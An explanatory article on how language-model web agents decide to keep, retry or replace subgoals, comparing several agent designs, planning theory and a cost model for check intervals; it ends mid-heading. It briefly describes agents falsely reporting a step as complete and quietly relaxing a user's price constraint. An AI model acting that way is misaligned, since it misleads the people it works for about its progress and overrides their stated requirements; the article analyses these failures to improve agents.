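# How language-model web agents keep or revise their subgoals, and where this goes wrong

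## What is a subgoal, and what can an agent do with it at each step?

A web agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks by operating web pages. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it finishes or something stops it. Most tasks worth handing over take many actions, so the agent works on one intermediate aim, or subgoal, at a time, such as filtering a list of products by price. After every action, the agent continues with the current subgoal, moves to the next one or changes the plan, even if its designers didn't make that decision a separate step.

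The running example is an invented request: "Buy me waterproof boots in size 42, for under 120 euros, delivered by Friday." The information needed to check these conditions, or constraints, is spread across different pages of a shop's website. The price appears in the list of results, the sizes in stock perhaps only on the product page, and the delivery date perhaps only at checkout. Benchmark tasks are similar. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask an agent to buy black-and-blue sneakers from a simulated shop that can withstand rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

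### The agent loop

An agent observes the page, reasons about it, acts, and observes the result. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) can give the model the page in three forms: the raw page code (HTML), a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, a shortened version of the code that keeps only the elements useful for displaying the content. Each element in the tree has a role (such as link or button), text, properties and a number. The agent can press "Add to Cart" by giving that button's number. Turning an intention into an action on the right element is called grounding. More recent environments combine these forms. For example, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) supplies both the tree and the screenshot.

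In *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives one snapshot of the page per turn and returns one action from a small set. It can click, fill in a field, choose an option, scroll, change tab, go back or forward, send the user a message, or stop and report success or failure.

Researchers usually formalise this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In the notation of Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, the agent's side of it is

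$$(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, H_t), \qquad H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here *t* is the step number and *x* is the user's task. At each step, the agent sees an observation *o*, writes reasoning text *r*, and then takes an action *a*. *H* is the history so far. The policy π is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible piece of reasoning and action, given the task and the history. The sign ~ means that the agent draws one of them according to these probabilities.

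The process is "partially observable" because the observation shows only part of the website's true state. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) count server databases and hidden page elements as part of that state. For example, the number of size 42 boots a shop has left is part of the state from the first step, but the agent sees it only if it opens the right page. The usual reward is sparse, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't show which subgoal went wrong.

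In the formula, subgoals are part of *r*, the reasoning text. There the agent interprets the page, keeps track of its subgoals and gives reasons for its next action, but none of this changes the website. The full history soon grows too long for the model to read, so practical agents carry forward a shortened record. Savadikar and colleagues point out that this record has to include which subgoals the agent has completed, which remain open and which attempts have already failed, because the current page does not show them. For example, a filtered list of boots looks the same whether the agent has opened none of them or rejected ten.

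### Plans as lists of subgoals

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, write a plan as a list, P = [g1, g2, …, gn], in which the agent carries out each subgoal through a sequence of clicks and keystrokes. After the sequence comes a postcondition check, a test of whether the page now shows what the subgoal was meant to bring about. The result determines whether the agent proceeds, retries or replans. For the boots, a reasonable plan (again invented) would be:

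- g1: search the shop for waterproof boots
- g2: narrow the results to size 42 and under 120 euros
- g3: open a promising pair and confirm that it is waterproof and in stock in size 42
- g4: put it in the basket and confirm delivery by Friday
- g5: place the order

The number of subgoals in a task depends partly on who divides it up and how. On tasks from live websites, the human-written plans that Aghzal and colleagues used averaged 3.04 subgoals, carried out in about seven actions. A language model planning the same tasks averaged 5.51 subgoals in plain English and 4.39 in PDDL, a formal planning language that spells out the preconditions and effects of each step. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study of agents that operate a whole desktop, divides its tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals, which a judge can check one by one and which depend on earlier ones.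 The percentage of subgoals completed is therefore not directly comparable between studies.

Some agents never write a list of subgoals. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) contrasts agents that decide step by step with agents that write the full plan in advance. A step-by-step agent's current subgoal is stated only in its reasoning text, if at all, so an observer may have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. In *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026), which falls between these two approaches, stating a subgoal is itself an action, like a click.

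Reinforcement learning has an older concept, the "option", that makes the decision to keep or switch subgoals explicit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an option by three components: the states in which it may start, a policy for acting while it runs, and a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that it stops in state s. A subgoal plus a way of pursuing it is very nearly an option, and choosing β amounts to deciding when to drop the subgoal. *LAGO* (2026), a system in which a main agent hands subtasks to helper agents, has an explicit termination rule. A subtask ends when the helper has completed it, verified it, failed at it or hit its execution limit. A web agent without such a rule relies on the language model's own judgement about when to stop.

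### The choices at each step

Seven moves cover most of what an agent can do with its current subgoal.

| Choice | What the agent does | Where it arises with the boots |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Goes on working towards the current subgoal | g3: several pairs on the list are still unopened |
| Mark done and advance | Takes the subgoal as achieved and starts the next | g2: the page shows both filters active, so on to g3 |
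| Retry another way | Pursues the same subgoal by other actions | g2: the price slider does not respond, so the agent types 120 into the "maximum" box |
| Replan locally | Retains the finished subgoals and rewrites the rest | g4: this pair arrives on Monday, so the agent adds "filter by express delivery" and chooses again |
| Replan globally | Discards the list and writes a new one | g4: the shop cannot deliver to anyone by Friday, so the agent plans afresh for another shop |
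| Go back | Returns to an earlier page | g3: the boots turn out to be merely "water-repellent", so back to the results |
| Commit | Takes the action that completes the task | g5: the agent places the order |

An agent keeps its subgoal when it retries, and switches to another when it advances or does either kind of replanning. Going back can be a way to keep the subgoal or to switch. WebArena's go-back action only returns to the previously visited URL, so boots already in the basket will normally stay there.

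A single yes-or-no question can determine whether a model replans locally or globally. In their replanning prompt, Aghzal and colleagues ask the model whether the original plan is salvageable. The model must list only the remaining steps if it answers yes, and write the whole plan again if it answers no.

Committing differs from the agent's other options because the agent may get no chance to correct it. In a question-answering task, the agent commits by giving its answer. In WebShop, it commits by choosing "buy", which ends the attempt and triggers the scoring. Yao and colleagues compute the score from the share of requested attributes, options and price limits that the product meets, and reduce it if the product is the wrong type. Waterproof boots in size 42 at 130 euros would meet two of the three conditions and score 2/3, which does not count as a success. The score does not take delivery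 dates into account.

An agent can also stop without committing. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, give their desktop agents a special action, FAIL, for declaring a task infeasible, and reward them for using it when the task really is infeasible. A run can also end without the agent choosing to stop; *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) lists execution errors, too many repeated actions and the step limit as causes. An agent can also end a task by accident. According to a survey of 17 agent frameworks in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), Anthropic's agent toolkit runs the loop until the model produces output with no tool call (a request for the software to do something). OpenAI's has a similar rule. Under such rules, a model ends the task if it writes only a comment when it should have clicked.

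### Two errors, and a third that resembles them

If the decision is whether to keep or to switch, an agent can get it wrong in two ways.

| | The situation calls for keeping | The situation calls for switching |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent keeps** | Correct: it goes on opening boots while suitable pairs remain | Error, too much persistence: it scrolls up and down a list that has no size 42, or goes on adjusting filters that are already right |
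| **The agent switches** | Error, switching too soon: it drops a search that would have worked, or orders before it has seen a delivery date | Correct: it moves on once the filters are set, or leaves a shop that cannot deliver by Friday |

Each error has two forms, because an agent can end a subgoal by achieving it or by giving up on it. The agent persists too long when it fails to notice that it has achieved the subgoal or that it cannot. It switches too soon when it wrongly believes it has achieved the subgoal or gives up on one that is feasible.

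Web agents fail in practice both by persisting too long with a subgoal and by switching too soon. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had human reviewers go through failed attempts by GPT 5.5 action by action. Their catalogue of failures includes scrolling loops and exact repetitions of an action, which are mostly cases of persisting too long. Premature answers and unfinished exploration are cases of switching too soon.

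The same catalogue contains failures that belong in neither cell, in which the agent picks a wrong value, or clicks and nothing on the page changes. The subgoal and the decision to pursue it were both right, but the agent carried out the subgoal badly. In the boots example, the agent would be right to work on g2 but would tick size 41. Better grounding would help with such failures, but more patience or a better plan would not.

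In practice the categories overlap. Suppose the click on "42" does not register, but the agent fails to notice and marks g2 as done. The agent has switched subgoals too soon, but the cause is a bad click. Gan and colleagues saw something similar in runs whose notes showed high completion despite a missing click or an unsaved form. They classify a failure by its first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially lowers the chance of finishing within the remaining steps. Aghzal and colleagues instead separate the causes experimentally by giving the agent a human-written list of subgoals, so that the remaining failures point mainly to execution.

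Filling in the table also requires knowing what the situation called for, which is often clear only afterwards. In a study by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, annotators marked which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and if so, whether the step advanced or completed it. These labels show when an agent keeps working on a subgoal that is already complete or infeasible. But the study notes that a feasible subgoal can look infeasible until someone finds the menu option it needs inside an unopened sub-menu. An agent that gives up at that point has made an error, though perhaps a reasonable one given what it had seen.

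The two errors also have different consequences. Too much persistence wastes steps, and although the step limit caps the waste, an agent that runs out of steps fails the task. Switching too soon can be easy to undo in the middle of a task but impossible to undo at the end, once the order has gone through.

### Where researchers test agents

Test environments trade control against realism. Self-hosted copies of websites start from the same state each time, which makes results repeatable. Live websites are more varied, but they change between runs. The scores also age fast. On OSWorld the best model completed 12.24% of tasks when the benchmark appeared in 2024, while Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA give 83.4% for Claude Opus 5, so a weakness documented in an early model may be much rarer now. These are the environments that matter most here:

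- WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, in which the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written instruction.
- WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted, working websites, among them a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's administration pages.
- WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 representative WebArena tasks, selected and refined for *VisualAgentBench* (2024).
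- Mind2Web-Live, which Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WebCanvas*, has 542 tasks on live websites (104 of them for testing) and scores an agent by "key nodes", steps that every route to the goal must pass through.
- Online-Mind2Web, from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites.
- OSWorld has 369 tasks on a full desktop computer, the browser included.

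## Which part of the agent decides to keep or replace a subgoal?

In most web agents, several components together determine whether to keep or replace a subgoal. The language model writes some text, ordinary code responds to it by fixed rules, and in some designs a second model call can override the first. Often the same model fills several roles, which differ in what each prompt contains and in what the code does with the reply. Aghzal and colleagues used one small model, GPT-5 nano, to carry out subgoals, check them and replan. *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo for both its planner and its browsing component.

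*A Survey of WebAgents* (2025) sorts agents by whether they split the task into subtasks explicitly or leave this to the model's reasoning. But the decision to keep or replace a subgoal depends less on whether the agent has a written list than on which part of the agent can cross items off it. Agents with very similar lists differ on this.

### One prompt does everything

The simplest design is just the agent loop, in which the model answers a single prompt with some reasoning and one action. This format is usually called ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". WebArena's own agent works this way. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* extracted the previous action, the reasoning for the next action, and the next action from the log of each of the agent's steps. There was no separate entry for a subgoal.

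The appendix to Aghzal and colleagues' paper gives an example of such a reply. The model must return a JSON object, a block of text with labelled fields, containing a thought, an action, the action's input, the number of the page element and a description. For the boots, the thought might be "The list still shows every size, so I should tick 42", and the action would be a click on that box. In their system, a separate planner supplies the subgoal. In a one-prompt agent, the only sign that the subgoal has changed may be that the next thought is about the price instead of the size.

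Only the model's own reasoning triggers a switch to a new subgoal. *WARC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of short tasks on archived websites, describes a web agent as greedily choosing the action that brings it closest to the goal from its current state. The agent stops once the task is complete or it judges the task infeasible. In principle, then, the model reconsiders everything at each step. It can drop a hopeless subgoal after one bad page, without following any procedure. It can just as easily drop a good subgoal, or continue with a bad one for as long as it keeps writing reasons to.

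Little can overrule the model in this design. The prompt from Aghzal and colleagues forbids repeating the previous step's action, which prevents the simplest loop, but an agent can still alternate between scrolling up and scrolling down. In *WebChallenger* (2026), code controls when the model observes the page again. The model can take up to five actions in a row before the software repeats the full observation routine, or fewer if the page address changes or a pop-up dialog appears. The run ends when the agent has verified that the task is complete or has used up its steps.

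*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) adds an evaluation module that writes a reflection on the result of each action. The agent stores this reflection in memory with the thought and the action. The planning module reads it at the next step but is not required to follow it. If the evaluation module writes that the size filter did nothing, for example, the agent changes course only if its next thought takes that into account.

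### A question after each subgoal

*Agent Lumos* (2023) separates planning from acting. A planning module writes a subgoal, another module turns it into executable actions, and an execution module carries them out. In the iterative version of the system, the planning module writes one subgoal at a time:

$$(T, s_1, e_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, e_{t-1}) \rightarrow s_t$$

T is the task, each *s* is a subgoal and each *e* is the result of carrying it out. The most recent subgoal and result come last because, according to the paper, they have more influence on the next subgoal. In one example, the task is to look at a photograph and say which country the device in the woman's hand comes from. The planner's first subgoal is to identify the brand. After receiving the result, "Nintendo", the planner sets a second subgoal, to name Nintendo's country.

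In the Lumos training data for web tasks, the prompt after each subgoal states that the agent has already carried it out and includes the question "Should we stop planning?" The model learns to answer either "No, I will keep planning", followed by the next subgoal, or "Yes, I will stop planning". For example, the plan for finding the cheapest unused wireless Logitech keyboard under 70 dollars has ten subgoals, from typing the search words to clicking on the cheapest keyboard, so the model answers "no" nine times and then "yes".

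Both answers to the question leave the current subgoal behind, since to "keep planning" means to write another one, so the model isn't choosing between keeping and switching. The question also presupposes that the last subgoal succeeded, and the model can't check this in the examples because their page description is "None". A model can learn from such data when a list of steps is complete, but it can learn little about how to tell whether a step has worked.

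When the system runs, the results *e* can include that information. For example, they can show the planner that a search for boots found nothing. The format still has no option for "try that again", so the planner would have to write the same subgoal a second time.

### A planner that hands out subtasks

Abuelsaad and colleagues divide Agent-E into a planner and a "browser navigation agent". The planner breaks the user's task into steps and gives the next one to the navigation agent, which starts each step with an empty chat history. The navigation agent reads the page, acts, and returns a summary of what it did, or an answer if the step was a question. The planner then decides what to do next. An average task took 25 model calls, 6.4 by the planner and 18.6 by the navigation agent.

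Only the planner can change the plan, but the browsing component's report triggers the switch. The browsing component chooses when to report, and so how long to persist with a step. It makes that choice without the history of earlier steps, and its job covers only the current one. The planner has the whole task, but the design deliberately shields it from the details of the page. If the browsing component wrongly reports that it has set the size filter, the planner will probably go on to the next step.

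Abuelsaad and colleagues reduce this risk in two ways. They tell the planner to add checks to its plan where necessary, by asking the browsing component a question. In one of their examples, the planner asked for a list of the search results, but there were none. It concluded that its query had been too narrow and wrote a new plan. The planner can also add a step that returns to an earlier page, because it has the page's address at each step.

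The other safeguard is "change observation". After each action, the software gives the browsing component a description of what changed on the page, such as a menu opening after a click. Without this, the component might treat a click on an airport field as a finished selection when the site still requires a choice from a drop-down list. This feedback makes the component less likely to report success falsely.

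### A check after each attempt

In the loop from Aghzal and colleagues, one component acts, and a separate prompt is then used to decide whether it has succeeded. The acting component's prompt contains the current subgoal, the subgoals already accomplished, the page and the history. The second prompt runs the postcondition check on the page and the history, and the reply gives an explanation, then YES or NO. For plans in PDDL, the prompt also includes the preconditions and effects of each step.

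Code turns this answer into a decision. If the answer is YES, the agent moves on to the next subgoal. If it is NO, the agent retries the same subgoal, and after several failed attempts it replans. In this design, the number of attempts allowed therefore limits how long the agent keeps trying a subgoal, but the paper by Aghzal and colleagues does not state that number.

For example, in one run on the website of Six Flags, an amusement park company, the task was to find the deals for its Great Escape park, and the current subgoal was to select that park. The agent opened the park menu, but all three attempts to choose the park failed. The check found that the agent had never selected the park, so the subgoal remained open even though the agent had opened the menu.

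The check's verdict of failure is final. The replanning prompt states that the earlier plan did not succeed and instructs the model to propose a new one. The model then judges whether the old plan is salvageable, and so how much of it to replace, but the prompt does not ask it whether the check was right. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that agents sometimes complete a task by a valid route that bypasses one of the listed subgoals. A loop that requires every subgoal could replan away from such a route.

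A wrong YES can do more lasting damage, because the subgoal joins the list of accomplished ones and the next prompts present its completion as fact. If the model later calls the plan salvageable, the prompt forbids it to repeat completed steps. Discarding the whole plan is the surest way to reopen a subgoal that the check passed by mistake. Aghzal and colleagues allowed one round of replanning, which raised the success rate in their experiment.

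### A review every few steps

In *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026), a Worker acts on the page and a Planner decides whether to keep or replace the subgoal. The Planner reviews progress every four steps by default, or earlier if the Worker signals that the task may be complete. It receives the state of the page, a condensed history and the "Ledger", a running record of the goal, the plan, the last three actions, useful facts and dead ends. It returns a JSON object with six fields: observation, challenges, done, next steps, final answer and reasoning.

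Only the Planner can declare the task done. Until it does, the Worker continues with the steps in the "next steps" field. The object has no field for the current subgoal, so the Planner keeps the subgoal by writing next steps that continue it and replaces it by writing different ones. Counting subgoal changes would therefore require comparing the meaning of successive lists of next steps.

The Worker may take up to five actions in a step, so as many as 20 can pass between two scheduled reviews. An action that changes the page ends the batch early. Mostafa and Saha say this lets the Planner re-engage, but in their pseudocode a page change does not call the Planner, which still runs only at the fourth step or when the Worker signals. If the boots page shows no results just after a review, the Planner will not revise the subgoal until the next scheduled review unless the Worker signals sooner.

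The Planner also depends on the Worker it supervises, because the Worker's side writes the Ledger and the Planner only reads it. If the Ledger doesn't record a failure as a dead end, the Planner can learn of it only from the page or the condensed history. An Orchestrator above both chooses between a plain web search and a browser session for each task. It can refuse to reassign a task once an earlier attempt has returned a substantive result. The full system completed 89.47% of the tasks in Mind2Web Hard, a set of 66 long tasks, but that score covers all the parts together and doesn't measure what the reviews contribute.

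### A tree of subgoals outside the model

*STRUCTUREDAGENT* stores the plan as a tree instead of leaving the model to manage it. An AND node is a subgoal that succeeds only if all its children do. An OR node holds alternatives and succeeds as soon as one of them does. Each branch ends in a single browser command. In the boots example, "narrow the results" could be an AND node with one child for the size and one for the price, and the price could be an OR node with the slider and the text box as alternatives.

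The software works through the tree one branch at a time and calls the model for specific jobs. The model answers each call in a fixed format:

- To expand a node, it states the node's type and lists the children, with a score for each alternative under an OR node.
- To repair a failed node, it writes PRUNE for children to remove and ADD for new ones.
- To judge whether an AND node has met its objective, it writes COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE.
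- After an action that may have changed the page, it can write PRUNE or UPDATE for unfinished nodes anywhere in the tree.

Most switches follow from the rules of the tree. If an alternative under an OR node fails, the software moves to the one with the next-highest score without asking for a new plan. If a child of an ordered AND node fails, the software deletes the later children and asks the model to repair the parent. After a limited number of repairs, it prunes the node and passes the failure up to the next level, where the same procedure repeats.

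The repair limit can override the model by ending a subgoal that the model would have kept repairing. The software also accepts a node without checking whether it is COMPLETE if the node has used up its repairs and its remaining children have succeeded.

A human operator can also intervene, because the plan is visible. In one example, the agent had to plan a drive between the home cities of the 1980 and 1991 Super Bowl winners. It assumed the cities were Pittsburgh and Washington without looking up the winners. When an operator inserted subgoals for identifying both teams, the agent found the correct route, from Pittsburgh to East Rutherford, New Jersey.

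The best available test of whether it helps to have software hold the tree is a comparison between *STRUCTUREDAGENT* and AgentOccam, an agent that lets the model build and maintain its own plan tree. With both running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, *STRUCTUREDAGENT* completed 52.6% of 630 WebArena tasks and AgentOccam 46.4%. The whole gain came from tasks on the shop and the forum, while AgentOccam was about a point ahead on maps and on the code-hosting site. With a different model, Kimi K2, and a subset of 281 tasks, the two were about level, at 40.1% and 39.9%.

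On 60 difficult Amazon tasks, three LLM judges (language models that score another model's run) put *STRUCTUREDAGENT* about seven points ahead on average, but human graders put it only two points ahead. The two systems also differ in how they summarise pages and take notes, so the figures are evidence that *STRUCTUREDAGENT* as a whole does better on some kinds of task, but only weak evidence that the tree alone helps.

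The agents behaved differently in one pair of runs, where they had to find three festive clothing trends on Pinterest, with matching shoes and a purse for each. AgentOccam persisted too long with one subgoal, running the same search for light pink sandals four times, and later left another too soon, giving up on the third trend after a single search. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* found items for all three trends in fewer steps. Its developers picked this example, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

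*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a tree outside the model, but its nodes are web pages. The subgoals are in a simple list, which the model writes before it has seen any of the site. Some will not fit the site, such as finding a sales report when there isn't one. So after every round of exploration, a function called subtask_update revises the current subgoal using the page and the history, even if the agent has made no progress. Once the agent meets the subgoal's success condition, the next subgoal becomes active.

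An LLM judge scores each page between 0 and 1 for the current subgoal, and the software continues from the page with the highest score. The wording of the subgoal therefore influences where the agent looks. If an update replaces an unreachable subgoal with an easier one, pages that the judge used to rate poorly may now score well. This is useful when the original subgoal was a bad guess about the site, but it could do harm when that subgoal came from the user's request.

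With GPT-4o, Branch-and-Browse completed 35.8% of WebArena tasks, compared with 23.9% when it was restricted to a single line of steps. He et al. attribute the gain largely to two time-saving mechanisms that let the agent explore more broadly and deeply: a shortcut for returning to earlier pages, and evaluation of branches before the agent explores them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of revising subgoals.

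### Does any agent print a keep-or-switch field?

None of these systems makes the model write at every step whether it is keeping or replacing its current subgoal, though some other agent may well do so. The closest equivalents in these systems occur only at certain moments, and each involves a slightly different decision.

| What the model writes | When | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep planning" and a new subgoal, or "stop planning" | After each subgoal | Whether the subgoal worked |
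| YES or NO to the postcondition | After each attempt | Whether another attempt is worthwhile |
| YES or NO to "salvageable" | After the attempts run out | Whether the check was right |
| "Done" and the next steps | Every four steps, or when the Worker signals completion | Whether the next steps continue the old subgoal |
| PRUNE and ADD | After a subgoal in the tree fails | Whether to stop repairing, which the limit can settle |

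An agent that replaces a subgoal usually leaves some trace of the change in the text, but it can keep one without writing anything, because it continues by default. If an agent scrolls through a list of boots ten times, the log may contain ten decisions to continue or none. This makes it hard to study why agents persist. Researchers can easily count replans, but it is much harder to find the times when an agent should have considered replanning and didn't.

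Aghzal and colleagues recommend a change that would partly fill this gap. Their executor has to choose a concrete browser action at every step, even when the page does not match the plan. They propose giving it more options, such as asking for clarification or requesting a new plan. If the agent still clicked, it would at least have had the option of requesting a new plan.

### When the filter returns no boots

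Suppose the agent has searched for waterproof boots, ticked size 42 and set the maximum price to 120 euros. The page shows both filters active and no results. The shop may not stock such boots, or it may list them as "rain boots", which the search missed. A sensible shopper would try other search terms before leaving the shop.

A one-prompt agent can respond to an empty search immediately. Its next thought might be "No results, so I'll search for rain boots", which is appropriate. It might also be "No results, so I'll raise the limit to 150 euros", which drops one of the user's constraints. Either change takes one line, and no other part of the agent checks it against the request.

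In the loop from Aghzal and colleagues, a lot depends on how the plan words the subgoal. Here g2 was to "narrow the results to size 42 and under 120 euros". The agent has literally done that, so the check may well return YES. The agent then advances to g3, finds no boots to open, and replans only when its attempts at g3 have run out. If g2 had been to "show boots in size 42 for under 120 euros", the check would have returned NO, revealing the problem one subgoal earlier. When the agent does replan, if the model calls the plan salvageable, it can write new remaining steps, starting with a search for rain boots. Otherwise, it will start again from the beginning.

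*STRUCTUREDAGENT* would probably mark g2 as successful under either wording, because a browser command counts as a success if it runs, and both filter commands ran. The completion check could reject g2, but *STRUCTUREDAGENT* found the check too strict for general use and applies it only at the root of the tree, to the task as a whole. The empty list is therefore dealt with at g3. The model can propose alternatives, such as other search words or a different product category, and the software tries them in order of their scores. If they all fail and no repairs are left, the software prunes g3, deletes g4 and g5, and prompts the model to repair the plan at the root, perhaps by adding another shop.

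Of these three agents, the one with the tree seems the most likely to try several searches before it leaves the shop, because it keeps a record of untried alternatives. However, the completion check at its root compares the result with the user's constraints only after the last subgoal, which in this task is to place the order. The Amazon tasks did not expose this weakness because they asked only for recommendations. An agent that spends the user's money would need the same check before g5.

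## How often should a subgoal be reconsidered?

An agent that reconsiders its subgoal after every click will eventually drop a good one, but an agent that never reconsiders can use up its whole step limit on a filter that doesn't work. Among existing designs, a one-prompt agent can change its subgoal at any step, while RunAgent SuperBrowser reviews its progress every four steps by default. Philosophers and AI researchers were studying this trade-off between stability and responsiveness in the 1980s, and most of their ideas still apply.

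### Plans that resist reconsideration

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, propose that an agent treat its plan as a commitment that limits further thinking, because the world can change while it thinks. Once the agent has a plan, it thinks about how to carry it out and by default ignores options that conflict with it. This works only if the plan is fairly stable. The plan should also be partial, because the agent can't foresee every detail. For example, someone can decide to buy a book today and leave open how to pay for it.

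In their architecture, a "compatibility filter" screens out options that conflict with the agent's plan, but a "filter override" lets some through if they point to a significant enough problem or opportunity. The agent is cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override and it reconsiders its plan, and bold when the option doesn't trigger the override and it keeps its plan.

An agent can make a mistake by reconsidering a subgoal or by failing to. Bratman and colleagues imagine a robot, Rosie, that sets out to fix a computer display by replacing the picture tube. If Rosie finds that the contrast is turned off, it should reconsider, because turning the contrast up is much cheaper than fitting a new tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie might compare repair with replacement at length and find repair slightly better. It would have done better to fit the new tube and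 go on to the next job.

No override can get every case right. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an agent stopped to think only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it could skip the thinking and just make the change. Tuning the override to prevent needless reconsideration makes the agent more likely to keep a subgoal it should have changed, and vice versa.

Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, adds that it can be reasonable to stick to a plan even when reconsidering would have changed it. An agent that comes to believe its plan is impossible must reconsider. But many discoveries are less decisive, such as finding that theatre tickets cost more than expected but are still affordable. The benefit of changing the plan may then not justify the effort of reconsidering it, partly because other plans already depend on the old one. Suppose a web agent has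 a suitable pair of boots in the basket and sees a similar pair for three euros less. Before switching, it would have to check the new pair's size, waterproofing and delivery date.

People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-term effects. Retry limits and review intervals serve much the same purpose in a web agent, so it makes sense to judge them by their results over many tasks, even if a limit occasionally stops a search that was about to succeed.

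### When may an agent drop a goal?

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), express commitment in formal logic, by making explicit when an agent may drop a goal. Their "persistent goal" can be written as

$$\text{P-GOAL}(x,\varphi) \equiv \text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,\varphi) \wedge \text{BEL}(x,\neg\varphi) \wedge \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,\varphi) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg\varphi),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,\varphi)\big)$$

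Here *x* is the agent, φ is what it wants to bring about, □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". The agent believes that φ is not true yet and has the goal that it will become true later. It will not drop the goal until it believes that φ is true or never will be. In the boots example, the agent would keep the subgoal "narrow the results to size 42" until it believed that the list was filtered or that the site could not filter it.

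This strict rule doesn't let an agent drop a subgoal that is possible but would take too long. An agent that could find the boots by opening 400 product pages would have to keep opening them. Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to hold a goal for a reason, and to drop the goal once it no longer believes the reason. That helps if the user cancels the order, but a subgoal can take too long even when the reason for it still holds.

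The rule also depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. An agent that wrongly concludes the size filter is broken may drop the subgoal without violating its commitment. The rule does not determine how often the agent should re-examine those beliefs.

### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested agents' commitment to their plans in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They found that commitment can be an effective strategy.

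Pollack replicated this in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer Tileworld with 14 degrees of commitment, 11 rates of change and 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate rates and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. In a slow world, the agents usually had enough time to think. As the world sped up, time spent thinking did more harm, but so did missing an opportunity, and eventually both agents failed at most of their tasks. Increasing commitment beyond a certain point brought no further gains.

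These results don't transfer directly to browsing, because most web pages stay the same while the model thinks. A shop may sell out of a size, but its list of boots rarely changes between two clicks. More often, the agent's knowledge changes because it opens a page and finds something unexpected. Thinking still takes time and money, and each time a language model reconsiders a subgoal, it may also decide wrongly.

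### What does a check cost?

Suppose that a subgoal is feasible and needs slightly more than 20 steps. After each step, a check asks whether the agent is stuck. The check wrongly answers "stuck" 5% of the time, its errors are independent, and the agent switches the first time it gets that answer. The chance of at least one needless switch in 20 checks is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If an agent checked each subgoal 20 times, and each check were independent and right 95% of the time, it would still abandon almost two out of three subgoals that it should have kept.

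Less frequent checks lower this risk, but they leave the agent working longer on a subgoal that has become unachievable. Suppose that a check always detects an unachievable subgoal, and that the subgoal is equally likely to become unachievable at any step between two checks. If the agent checks every *N* steps, it wastes (*N* − 1)/2 steps on average and *N* − 1 at worst.

| Steps between checks | Checks in 20 steps | Chance of a needless switch | Steps wasted on a dead subgoal: average (worst) |
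|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 64% | 0 (0) |
| 2 | 10 | 40% | 0.5 (1) |
| 4 | 5 | 23% | 1.5 (3) |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 4.5 (9) |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 9.5 (19) |

The best interval depends on the share of subgoals that die, *q*, and on the number of steps lost through a needless switch, *C*. The expected loss per subgoal is

$$L(N) = (1-q)\,C\,\big(1-0.95^{20/N}\big) + q\,\frac{N-1}{2}$$

If a needless switch wastes ten steps and one subgoal in five becomes a dead end, the best interval in the table is to check every ten steps, with an expected loss of about 1.7 steps. Checking after every step raises the expected loss to about 5.1 steps. If half of all subgoals become dead ends, the best interval is every four steps, with an expected loss of about 1.9 steps.

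These numbers are only illustrative, and the weakest assumption is probably that errors are independent. A model that misreads a greyed-out button once will probably misread it again. If the errors were perfectly correlated, 20 checks would carry the same 5% risk as one. The true risk is likely between 5% and 64%.

Correlated errors also weaken the obvious remedy, which is to switch only after two "stuck" answers in a row. If errors were independent and the agent checked at every step, this rule would cut the risk from 64% to about 4%, though the agent would waste one more step on a dead subgoal. The rule would not reduce the risk at all if errors were perfectly correlated.

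The assumption that the check never misses a dead subgoal is also generous. If each check had a 30% chance of missing one, again independently of the other checks, the average number of wasted steps with ten steps between checks would rise from 4.5 to about 8.8.

### A subgoal held for three steps

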